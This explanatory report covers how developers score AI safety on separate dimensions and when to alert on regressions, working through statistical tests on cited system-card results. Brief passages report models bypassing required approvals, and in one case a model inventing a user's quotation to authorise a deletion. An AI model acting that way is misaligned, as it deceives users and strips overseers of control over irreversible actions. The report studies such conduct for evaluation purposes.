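# Scoring AI safety on separate dimensions and alerting when any one gets worse

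## Safety dimensions, regressions and alerts

Companies that build large language models test each new model for safety before releasing it, and the larger ones report separate scores for different kinds of behaviour. These include how the model responds to talk of self-harm, whether it will help with fraud, and whether it tells users the truth about work it has done. Each separately scored kind of behaviour is a safety dimension. The developer compares each score with that of an earlier model, the baseline, to find dimensions where the new model does worse. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after every change to see whether something that used to work has broken.

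A regression is a real worsening on a safety dimension, and an alert is a signal that a score has worsened by more than some rule allows. Alerts can be false, because scores can fall by chance, and they can miss regressions too small to trigger the rule. A developer could instead monitor one overall score, usually an average of the dimensions. The question is whether alerts on single dimensions catch failures that an overall score would miss, or whether they give more assurance than the scores can support.

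### From prompts to a decision

The sequence has six steps: choose the dimensions, build test prompts for each, score the responses, compare with a baseline, apply an alert rule, and decide what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows nearly all of it in one table. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

OpenAI's dimensions are eight categories of content that its policies restrict. OpenAI chooses the boundaries between them and sometimes changes them. For this card, it merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore" to distinguish it from requests for help with violent crime.

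The prompts come from real conversations with users, and OpenAI deliberately picked difficult ones in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Its earlier, easier tests had become saturated: models scored so near the maximum that the scores no longer distinguished between them. Because the prompts were chosen for difficulty, the error rates do not estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

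A response passes if it does not break the relevant policy, and the category's score is the share of responses that pass. OpenAI tests the model without the product's filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls this measure the "safe completion rate" and applies it to a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the October model GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section for these evaluations.

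OpenAI used GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in that line, as the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant. It takes comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models because policies, graders and prompt sets change over time, so scores from old system cards are generally not comparable. The choice of baseline can determine whether a score counts as a decline. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878, slightly below GPT-5.3 Instant (0.884) but well above GPT-5.1 Instant (0.836).

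The alert rule is an asterisk. OpenAI prints one beside any score that differs from the baseline by a statistically significant amount.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | |
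| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | |

Six scores fell and two got an asterisk. The 7.7-point fall on hate did not get one, but the smaller fall on sexual content did. This is because of how the test works, as the worked example below shows.

### Anthropic's behavioural audit

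Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also runs an audit that applies the dimensions in the judging instead of the prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the audit. The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some are attempts at misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and some are routine work.

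A second AI model, the investigator, runs each scenario with the model under study. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, and either makes up the results of software tools or connects the model to real ones on an isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. Two different investigators each run the conversation scenarios once, bringing the total to about 4,100 sessions per model studied.

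A judge model, here the older Claude Mythos 5, then reads each session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, including deceiving users, flattering them, cooperating with fraud, ignoring explicit constraints, and acting without an approval that the task required. The judge scores every session on every dimension unless the dimension could not possibly apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. Most such scores are presumably close to the minimum, so a dimension's average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic accepts this and treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

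The "misaligned behavior" dimension is a catch-all that comes close to an overall score, though the judge assigns it directly rather than averaging the others. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Opus 5 was a hard baseline to beat, since Anthropic had described it as its most aligned model to date on this audit. Results on narrower dimensions were mixed, with Mythos 5.1 accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 but ignoring explicit constraints less often than earlier models.

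OpenAI prints an asterisk, while Anthropic draws a 95% confidence interval around each average and describes in words which dimensions moved. Anthropic's approach leaves more to judgement. Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of its alignment findings, and the review mentioned a borderline result on a sensitive-content dimension that the draft had left out. Anthropic replied that it had omitted the result because the result was within noise.

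### Noise, false alarms and misses

Safety scores can vary even when the model hasn't changed, which is called sampling noise. A set of prompts is a sample from all the conversations a model might have, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Judge models can also score the same answer differently from run to run. An unchanged model that passes 90 prompts out of 100 might pass 86 or 93 of a fresh hundred.

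A confidence interval is a range around a score that shows how much of this noise to expect. For 90 passes out of 100, the 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. The "95%" means that if a developer repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true pass rate.

Because scores are noisy, an alert rule can raise a false alarm when nothing has worsened or miss a real decline. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the developer accepts. At the usual 5% level, a comparison of two equally safe models should produce a "significant" difference at most one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. A test with 80% power to detect a ten-point fall will miss one such fall in five.

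A stricter significance level leads to fewer false alarms but more missed regressions. Adding prompts can reduce the misses without increasing false alarms, but someone has to write and grade them.

### One comparison worked through

The test behind OpenAI's asterisks is the exact paired McNemar test. "Paired" means that both models answer the same prompts. Suppose there are 100 of them, with these results:

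| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 78 | 12 |
| **Old model fails** | 4 | 6 |

The old model passes 90 prompts and the new one 82, a net fall of 8 points. The two models had the same result on 84 prompts, which therefore don't show which model is safer. The test uses only the 16 prompts on which the models differed. If the models were equally safe, each of those 16 would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 16 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4.

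Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 2,517 contain 12 or more heads, a probability of about 0.038. The two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the new model's favour, which doubles the probability to about 0.077. This is the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed. It is above 0.05, so a 5% rule raises no alert. If one more prompt had changed sides, making the split 13 to 3, the p-value would have been 0.021 and the rule would have raised an alert.

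The test can miss a real regression when it uses too few prompts, so the lack of an alert doesn't show that the model is as safe as before. Suppose these rates are the true ones, with only the new model failing on 12% of prompts and only the old model failing on 4%. With 100 prompts, the test would raise an alert for this eight-point regression only about 44% of the time. With 400 prompts and the same proportions (48 failures by only the new model and 16 by only the old one), the p-value drops below 0.0001.

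The choice of test also affects whether an alert triggers. A developer who cares only about declines could use a one-sided test, and its p-value of 0.038 would trigger the alert on the same data. A rule that triggers only when two confidence intervals no longer overlap is much more lenient towards the new model. In the example, the intervals are about 83% to 94% and 73% to 88%, so they overlap and the alert would not trigger. For independent samples with intervals of equal width, the overlap disappears only at a p-value of about 0.006. OpenAI used this reasoning for a test of gender stereotyping in the same card. The measured bias rose from 0.0072 to 0.0101, and the company found no meaningful difference because the intervals overlapped, although overlap alone does not establish that.

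The McNemar test also explains the odd pattern in OpenAI's table. Its p-value depends on how many prompts the models disagree on and how many of those favor each model. An eight-point fall on 100 prompts gives a p-value of 0.008 if the split is 8 to 0, and 0.22 if it is 20 to 12. The sexual-content category probably had more prompts than the hate category, or fewer on which the models disagreed.

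On extremism, GPT-5.3 Instant had a perfect score, so the two models' results differ only on prompts that GPT-5.5 Instant failed. Five such failures give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. The drop to 0.943 got no asterisk, so GPT-5.5 Instant failed at most five prompts, assuming a 5% significance level and one graded answer per prompt. The category therefore held at most 88 prompts. On a set that small, a model can go from a perfect score to failing more than 5% of prompts without triggering an alert.

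### Alerts, gates and monitoring

An alert is a notice that a score has worsened, and a gate is a rule that blocks a release until the alert is resolved. The two asterisks on GPT-5.5 Instant were alerts. OpenAI still released the model, relying on a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content and on further protections for users it believes to be under 18. For GPT-6 Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, OpenAI introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" that came before wider use of the model inside the company. These were closer to a gate.

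Both kinds of rule can apply to tests before release, when the developer controls the prompts and can compare two models directly. Monitoring after release covers real use. Astra's includes a system for internal use that pages staff, who can then stop the work in progress. A particular behaviour triggers this alert, rather than a comparison of scores.

Real traffic shows what users do, including changes in their behaviour that a fixed test set can't capture. But bad responses are rare, so their frequency is hard to measure precisely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and notes that these measurements have wide error bars for this reason. OpenAI keeps measuring after launch to narrow them.

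Prepared tests and A/B tests can also disagree. On emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the prepared test but better in the A/B test, with high statistical confidence in the A/B result. Both results may be right, because the prepared test uses very long conversations that already contain bad behaviour from earlier models, which is close to a worst case, while the A/B test reflects ordinary use. When one test triggers an alert and the other shows an improvement, the developer still has to decide which matters more.

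### Three positions

Some argue that developers should score each safety dimension separately and raise an alert when any one declines, because an average can hide a failure in a single dimension. Others argue that developers should judge a model by one combined score, because small declines spread over many dimensions or releases can fail to trigger any of the separate alerts. A third view is that good scores on separate dimensions offer little assurance, because serious failures can arise between the dimensions or outside all of them.

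## The case for separate scores: one decline can vanish in an average

An overall score is usually a weighted average, and a weighted average can stay level while one of its parts falls a long way. Write s₁ to sₖ for a model's scores on k dimensions and w₁ to wₖ for their weights, which add up to 1. The overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

and between one model and the next it changes by

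ΔS = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₖΔsₖ

where Δ means "change in". Suppose there are ten dimensions with equal weights of 0.1. A 20-point fall on one of them takes 2 points off the overall score. If the other nine each rise by about 2.2 points, they add the 2 points back and the overall score doesn't move.

A decline in one dimension can escape notice even if no other dimension improves. If an alert is set to go off when the average score drops by 3 points, a single dimension out of ten has to fall by 30 points to trigger it, and one out of sixteen has to fall by 48. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 Instant, the unweighted average of the eight categories fell by 4.4 points, from 0.901 to 0.857, while the score for gore fell by 16.4. A developer watching only the average would have seen a decline, but not which category fell most or by how much.

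Sometimes the number of prompts in each category unintentionally sets the weights. If a developer pools all its prompts and reports the overall pass rate, a category with 50 of the 1,000 prompts gets a weight of 0.05, however serious the harm.

### Whether a gain can make up for a loss

The cancellation is a problem only if the gains don't make up for the loss, and in safety there is good reason to think they often don't. If a model produces less hate speech but gives more help with weapons, the people spared the abuse are mostly not the people the weapons would hurt, and the harm from the weapons may be much larger and impossible to undo.

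A weighted average can reflect severity, but a gain in one area can still hide a loss in another. If weapons count ten times as much as hate speech, a ten-point gain on hate speech cancels a one-point loss on weapons. A point may also mean something different in each area, in which case the average has no clear meaning. Anthropic, for example, grades long test conversations against a different rubric for each risk area and warns against comparing the scores across areas.

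If gains on one dimension could never offset a loss on another, though, a model that did half a point worse on gore and much better on everything else would count as a step backwards. With many dimensions, some score nearly always falls. It is more plausible that some losses are too large, or on too serious a dimension, for gains elsewhere to offset. This supports giving each dimension its own alert threshold, so that small trade-offs don't trigger alerts.

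### Combining rules that limit compensation

A developer who wants a single number can also combine the scores with a rule other than the average. An average is a compensating rule because a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another. The minimum, which takes the lowest score as the overall score, is non-compensating. Other rules, such as the geometric mean, fall in between. The geometric mean is the kth root of the product of the k scores, so a very low score drags the result down.

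Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, a public ranking of 26 language models, compared three ways to combine a safety score x with a capability score y, each between 0 and 1. The simple average is (x + y)/2. The root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), gives extra credit for one very high score. The third rule measures how far the model is from a perfect score on both:

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

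A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.70 from the average, 0.73 from the root mean square and 0.64 from the distance rule. A model with 0.7 on both gets 0.70 from all three. Li and colleagues chose the distance rule because it rewards balance. They designed it for safety against capability, but it extends easily to several safety dimensions. Here is how the rules treat the ten-dimension example, if every score starts at 90:

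| Rule | Before: ten scores of 90 | After: one score of 70, nine of 92.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Geometric mean | 90.0 | 89.7 | −0.3 |
| Distance to the best score | 90.0 | 88.0 | −2.0 |
| Minimum | 90.0 | 70.0 | −20.0 |

A geometric mean penalizes a low score heavily mainly when that score is near zero. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) uses one to combine four sub-scores for twelve models, and one model's composite is zero. That can happen because the sub-scores are relative, with the worst of the twelve models on each getting 0 and the best getting 100. When pass rates lie between 80% and 100%, as they often do in developers' own tests, the geometric mean behaves almost like an ordinary average and can hide a decline in one dimension.

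The minimum has a different weakness, because it reflects only the lowest score. If a model's lowest score is 45, another score can drop from 98 to 46 without changing the minimum. A developer can avoid this by taking the minimum of the changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. This gives the worst change on any dimension, and an alert that triggers when that change passes a limit is equivalent to separate alerts with a common threshold.

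The stage at which the developer applies the rule also matters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for organising test results under the European Union's code of practice for AI models, offers a "worst-case" setting. It takes the lowest score that each test item received under different conditions, then averages those minimums over a group of items. This stops a good response from offsetting a bad one to the same item, but high scores on other items still can. Similarly, *Libra-Leaderboard* uses a distance rule that stops capability from fully compensating for poor safety, but its table of safety results summarises each model with a plain average. The top model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averages 0.90 there despite scoring 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its instructions.

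### How unevenly real models score

Such gaps are common. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten safety policies and used an AI system called Aymara to generate 25 adversarial prompts for each. Twenty commercial models answered the prompts in May and June 2025, and Aymara marked each response safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that Aymara marked inconsistently, which left about 22 per policy. A human rater who had not seen Aymara's marks agreed with 93% of them in a sample.

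The mean score was 73.2%, but the average was 95.7% on misinformation and only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%. It got 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, which no model beat, and averaged about 91% across the other nine domains.

The 45.5% score represents ten safe responses to 22 prompts. Its 95% interval is wide, from about 27% to 65%, but still far below 91%. The policy itself is a more serious concern, because Contreras counts impersonating a public figure as a violation but concedes that developers may see it as satire or creative writing. Some of these "failures" may therefore be deliberate choices. The study also measured each model only once, so it shows that a model can score well overall and very poorly on one dimension, but not that a dimension got worse while the overall score stayed high.

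### Regressions in a few categories

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) compared four successive generations of Google's Gemma models. Mitra ran an evolutionary search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The search varied the tactic, text encoding and harmful request, and kept the most successful attack for each combination of tactic, encoding and type of harm. An attack succeeded if a judge model classified the response as harmful and not a refusal. Each figure below is the mean of up to three searches, and higher is worse.

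| Attack success rate, % | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 7.4 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Copyright | 34.3 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Harassment | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Other harmful content | 4.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Illegal activities | 21.3 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Misinformation | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| **Overall** | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |

The overall rate rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, so an overall score would have revealed this regression, but not that it was concentrated in two of the seven categories. The rate rose by 36 points for cybercrime and 63 points for misinformation. Among the other five categories, some rose and others fell, and their average barely changed.

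Gemma 4 is a better example of cancellation. Its overall rate is a third lower than Gemma 2's, but its misinformation rate is three times as high. A developer comparing it with Gemma 2 on the overall rate alone would have recorded an improvement.

These figures are noisy. The three searches against Gemma 2 gave cybercrime rates of 11%, 50% and 81%, so the rise to 83% may be partly luck. Gemma 4's misinformation rate had a standard deviation of 31 points between searches. The rise in misinformation from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is much steadier, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 points. Three searches per model are too few for any of these differences to reach the usual 5% significance level, and Mitra doesn't claim they do. The judge is also a weak point, since a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses the judge had labelled harmful, including six of nine on misinformation.

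In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked every question 50 times to reduce the noise. The set had 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of whether the model follows instructions exactly. A question counted as reliably regressed if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. As a check, Xu and Wu randomly reassigned the answers 1,000 times between the two models being compared, and found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

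Three upgrades (from 5.4 to 5.5, from 5.5 to Sol, and directly from 5.4 to Sol) on three benchmarks gave nine comparisons. The benchmark score rose in six of them, but in each of those six the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. On instruction following, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. It did reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

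Xu and Wu measured capability, not safety. They also picked benchmarks on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, which makes changes more frequent than they would be on a saturated safety test. We therefore can't infer from this study how often refusals or honesty behave the same way. Still, it is the cleanest of these results, and it makes it hard to assume that a higher average means every score improved.

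### Finding the cause

Separate scores also help engineers decide where to start investigating a decline. Anthropic tests its models on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model), Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from one area, illegal substances. If the areas have equal weight, Fable 5.1 must have scored more than 13 points lower than Opus 5 there.

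Anthropic could then see that the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give closely related practical details in the name of reducing harm. In one test it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, and the grading is deliberately strict, so the drop in the score may overstate the danger. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.53% of the time and Opus 5 98.54%.

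Two scores that move in opposite directions can help explain a model's behaviour. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 bypassed required approvals slightly more often than Opus 5, but was slightly less likely to probe the limits of its permissions without being asked. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks rather than seeking more control in general. An average of the two scores would have shown little change and given no evidence for either explanation.

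Xu and Wu give a similar example from capability testing. On instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when differences in surface formatting were allowed. Almost all of the regression was in exact formatting, which matters much more to software that reads the output than to a person.

The diagnostic argument supports keeping separate scores more strongly than it supports alerting on them. A developer could watch the overall score and check the separate scores only when it falls. That would have worked for Fable 5.1's decline on harmful requests. It fails when gains on other dimensions cancel out a decline, because the overall score doesn't fall and the developer has no reason to check.

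### A dimension is also an average

The score for a single dimension can hide a decline in the same way an overall score can. Suppose a self-harm score averages results from seven languages, weighted equally. A 21-point fall in Hindi lowers the score by 3 points, but gains of 3.5 points in each of the other six languages cancel that out. A developer who sets an alert only on the self-harm score has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that gains in some languages can offset a decline in another.

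In Anthropic's audit, even a single dimension's average can greatly dilute a change, because it includes many sessions where the behaviour could hardly arise. If 41 of the roughly 4,100 sessions (1%) gave the model a realistic chance to help with a radiological weapon, and its score got worse by 4 points in each of them on a scale that goes up to 10, the average would get worse by 0.04 points.

How much this matters depends on the alert rule. Sessions in which both models get the lowest possible score add almost no noise, so including them barely weakens a significance test. But a fixed threshold, such as an alert when the average worsens by 0.2, would miss the change, and a person looking at a chart probably would too. Splitting the average helps, and Anthropic does this in part by reporting separate scores for misaligned behaviour in coding sessions and in sessions on a graphical desktop.

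But if safety is split into too many scores, each may rest on too few prompts to detect all but large declines. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) divides safety into 335 risks, which its results table groups into about 40 categories. Even these broader categories show weaknesses that an overall score hides. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.89 overall but 0.21 on automated decision-making. Each of the 335 risks, however, has only eight prompts, made up of two prompts in four languages. If a developer marked them pass or fail and compared two models with the paired McNemar test at the 5% level, an alert would require at least six of the eight to go from pass to fail and none to go the other way, which is a fall of at least 75 percentage points.

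Asking each question many times does not make up for having too few questions. In Xu and Wu's knowledge benchmark, the score for military science fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then rose by 16 points with Sol. That category had only four questions, so even with fifty attempts at each, the score is a poor measure of military science as a whole. Splitting scores more finely also makes false alarms more likely, because more scores can fall by chance.

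The objection to letting gains offset losses also suggests how far to divide a dimension. Its parts deserve separate scores if a gain in one would not make up for a loss in another. Few people would accept worse handling of self-harm in Hindi in return for better handling in French, so each language should have its own score, but two wordings of the same request can reasonably share one. Each part then needs enough prompts to detect the smallest fall that would matter. If an important part has too few, the developer can write more or read the responses one by one.

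For very rare behaviour, reading individual cases may be the only option. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user.

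## The case for an overall score: small declines can escape every separate alert

A model can get slightly worse at many things at once. Each drop may be too small to distinguish from noise, even though the model as a whole has clearly declined. Combining the scores makes the decline easier to detect, because noise raises some scores and lowers others, while a real decline lowers most of them.

Small declines in many categories can do as much harm as a large decline in one. Suppose users make the same number of requests in each of twenty categories, and a harmful answer is equally serious in all of them. A model that gives one more harmful answer per hundred requests in every category does the same extra damage as a model that gives twenty more per hundred in a single category. Separate alerts will probably catch the large decline but may miss the twenty small ones.

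### Twenty small falls or one large one

Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent dimensions and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm across the whole set. We can measure declines in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of the noise in one comparison. If a dimension has 400 prompts and the two models get different results on 10% of them, one standard error is about 1.6 points.

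A pooled test adds up the changes on all the dimensions and raises an alert if the total is low enough. If every dimension falls by one standard error, the total fall is 20 standard errors. The noise in the total grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is √20, or about 4.47. The total fall is therefore 20/4.47 ≈ 4.47 times its own noise. A one-sided 5% test triggers at 1.645 times the noise, so its power is

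Φ(4.47 − 1.645) ≈ 99.8%

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is below x.

Separate tests have to share the 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides it equally, so each test gets 0.25% and triggers only at a measured fall of 2.81 standard errors. A dimension that has really fallen by one standard error reaches that point about 3.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

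1 − (1 − 0.0354)²⁰ ≈ 51%

Separate alerts work better than an overall score when one dimension falls sharply. If one dimension falls by four standard errors and the others don't change, the total falls by only 0.89 of its own standard error, so the pooled test usually misses it.

| What really happened | Pooled test raises an alert | At least one separate test raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 dimensions fell by one standard error | 99.8% | 51% |
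| Five fell by two standard errors | 72% | 70% |
| One fell by four standard errors | 23% | 89% |
| Nothing changed | 5% | 5% |

The 51% figure overstates how well the separate tests work. When all twenty dimensions have declined, the tests flag only 0.7 of them on average. A developer who gets one alert will naturally look for a problem in that category and conclude that the other nineteen are fine.

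A developer can run both kinds of test and give each half of the 5% false-alarm rate. The pooled test still detects the diffuse decline 99% of the time, and the separate tests still detect the single large fall at least 84% of the time. Splitting the rate reduces power very little, so the comparison supports adding a pooled test more than it supports dropping the separate ones.

### Pooled tests on compressed models

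Developers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run face the same choice, since they need to know whether it has lost accuracy on any of several benchmarks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared three ways of combining the evidence:

- The pooled test treats all the benchmarks as one large question set and applies a one-sided McNemar test.
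- The "max drop" test takes the most significant fall on any one benchmark and compares it with the worst falls that chance alone produces in simulations.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and combines them as −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ), which is large when many of the p-values are fairly small or one is tiny.

They simulated 1,000 comparisons for each number of benchmarks from one to twenty, with models that disagreed on 10% of the questions. In one scenario, 52% of the disagreements on every benchmark went against the new model, and the pooled test had the most power. In the other, 58% went against it on one benchmark and the disagreements on the other benchmarks were evenly split, and the max drop test had the most power. Fisher's method ranked between the two tests in both scenarios.

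On real models, the choice of test mattered less. Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions of four models on five or six benchmarks, and the pooled and max drop tests gave the same result for 12 of them at the 5% level. The exception was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost only 0.11 points overall. The max drop test flagged it (p = 0.014) and the pooled test did not (p = 0.21), largely because of a graduate-level science benchmark where 17 answers went from right to wrong and four went the other way. With 13 versions tested, one such result could easily be chance. Both tests flagged a compressed Mistral model, but the pooled test gave a much smaller p-value (0.000013, compared with 0.008 for max drop). These benchmarks measure accuracy and have up to 12,000 questions each. A safety category may have only a few dozen prompts, so a separate test would miss many more real declines.

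Kübler and colleagues point out another advantage of pooling: the result does not depend on how the developer groups the questions. Every question counts equally, whichever benchmark it belongs to. When OpenAI merged harassment into hate, it changed what a separate alert on either could detect, but a pooled test on the same prompts would have produced the same result before and after. The drawback is that large sets dominate, so one with no real change dilutes a decline elsewhere. In Kübler and colleagues' full suite, nearly half of the questions came from one benchmark.

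### Thirteen of fifteen scores fell

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant look like a broad decline with two larger falls. Six of the eight content scores fell. Only gore and sexual content got an asterisk, but the categories without one fell by 2.3 points on average.

OpenAI also scored the model on four kinds of harmful image input and on three kinds of long simulated conversation, about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. All seven scores fell, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. OpenAI described the image results as on par with the previous model's and the conversation results as largely comparable.

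Thirteen of the 15 scores fell. A sign test gives a rough idea of how surprising that is. If the two models were equally safe, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of at least 13 falling would be (105 + 15 + 1)/32,768, or about 0.004. OpenAI's card includes neither this test nor the averages, but both can be calculated from the scores it published.

The 0.004 overstates the evidence. It assumes that the scores are independent, but self-harm appears in all three sets of tests, and hate, extremism and sexual content each appear in two. A single change in how the model handles self-harm could lower three scores. GPT-5.3 Instant also had perfect scores on three of the fifteen, so those three could not rise. Without them, 10 of 12 scores fell, and the probability is about 0.019. The sign test also doesn't measure size, so a fall of 0.1 points counts as much as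 the 16.4-point fall on gore.

A pooled McNemar test would be better, but it needs the number of prompts on which the two models disagreed, which OpenAI doesn't publish. OpenAI has the paired answers for every category, so it could run the test without collecting new data. The extremism scores of 0.943 and 0.981 fit a set of 53 prompts, if OpenAI graded one answer to each. The 5.7-point fall on extremism would then be only three answers.

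### The same models, scored again

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of ChatGPT, includes new scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. This time 10 of the 15 fell, four rose and one tied. The card also compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Comparison | Scores that fell | Sign test | Average change, eight content categories | Average change without gore and sexual content |
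|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant, scored in May | 13 of 15 | 0.004 | −4.4 points | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant, scored again in August | 10 of 14 (one tie) | 0.09 | −3.6 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) to GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 of 15 | 0.004 | −2.0 points | −0.6 points |

The August scores weaken the case that GPT-5.5 Instant declined broadly. Gore and sexual content, the two categories OpenAI had flagged in May, account for about nine-tenths of the net fall in the August average. The 7.7-point fall on hate disappeared, with both models scoring 1.000. OpenAI's tests change between cards, so the August scores are not an exact repeat of the earlier test. Still, a decline that mostly disappears when the measurement changes slightly is weak evidence of a real regression.

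GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. Thirteen of its scores fell, and three of the declines were significant: gore, sexual content and self-harm in long conversations. The other declines were mostly small, and the same caveats about overlapping categories apply.

Pooling also can't remove an error that affects many scores in the same direction. If a new model writes longer answers and the graders mark long answers more harshly, every score falls a little, and the pooled test will reliably detect the fall even though the model is no less safe. OpenAI found a mistake of this general kind on one dimension. The full GPT-5.5 model scored only 0.868 on hate, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Engineers know which answers to read after an alert on hate, but after a pooled alert they might have to read samples from every category.

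### How OpenAI read the results

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant category by category and called it comparable on everything except gore and sexual content. It defined "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different", so a model with a real decline too small for the test to detect also counts as comparable.

The safeguards OpenAI cited for the two flagged categories cover graphic erotic content for all users, but gore only for users the company believes are under 18. Its gore policy covers only gratuitously graphic content, not violent roleplay or help with violence, so the largest fall in the table was probably among the less dangerous ones.

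OpenAI also checked the mental-health results against real use. In online experiments before launch, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It planned to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. A drop of a few points on such hard prompts may correspond to a very small change in ordinary conversations, which an online experiment could easily miss.

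The biological safety tests showed a much larger gap, this time between GPT-5.5 Instant and the more capable GPT-5.5 Thinking. On the harder set of synthetic prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant gave a safe response 48.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This decline was concentrated enough to find without a pooled test. OpenAI responded by testing each model together with the automated monitors that interrupt dangerous conversations, and the figures rose to 92.3% and 94.9%.

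### Losses that build up over releases

A decline can also be spread over time. In the May card, the scores on sexual content involving minors for four successive Instant models were:

| Model | Score | Change from previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.924 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.908 | −1.6 points |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.845 | −6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.810 | −3.5 points |

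OpenAI scored all four for the same card, and the total fall is 11.4 points. OpenAI used asterisks to mark significant changes from the previous model only, and the last step got none, so the table doesn't show whether the whole fall was significant.

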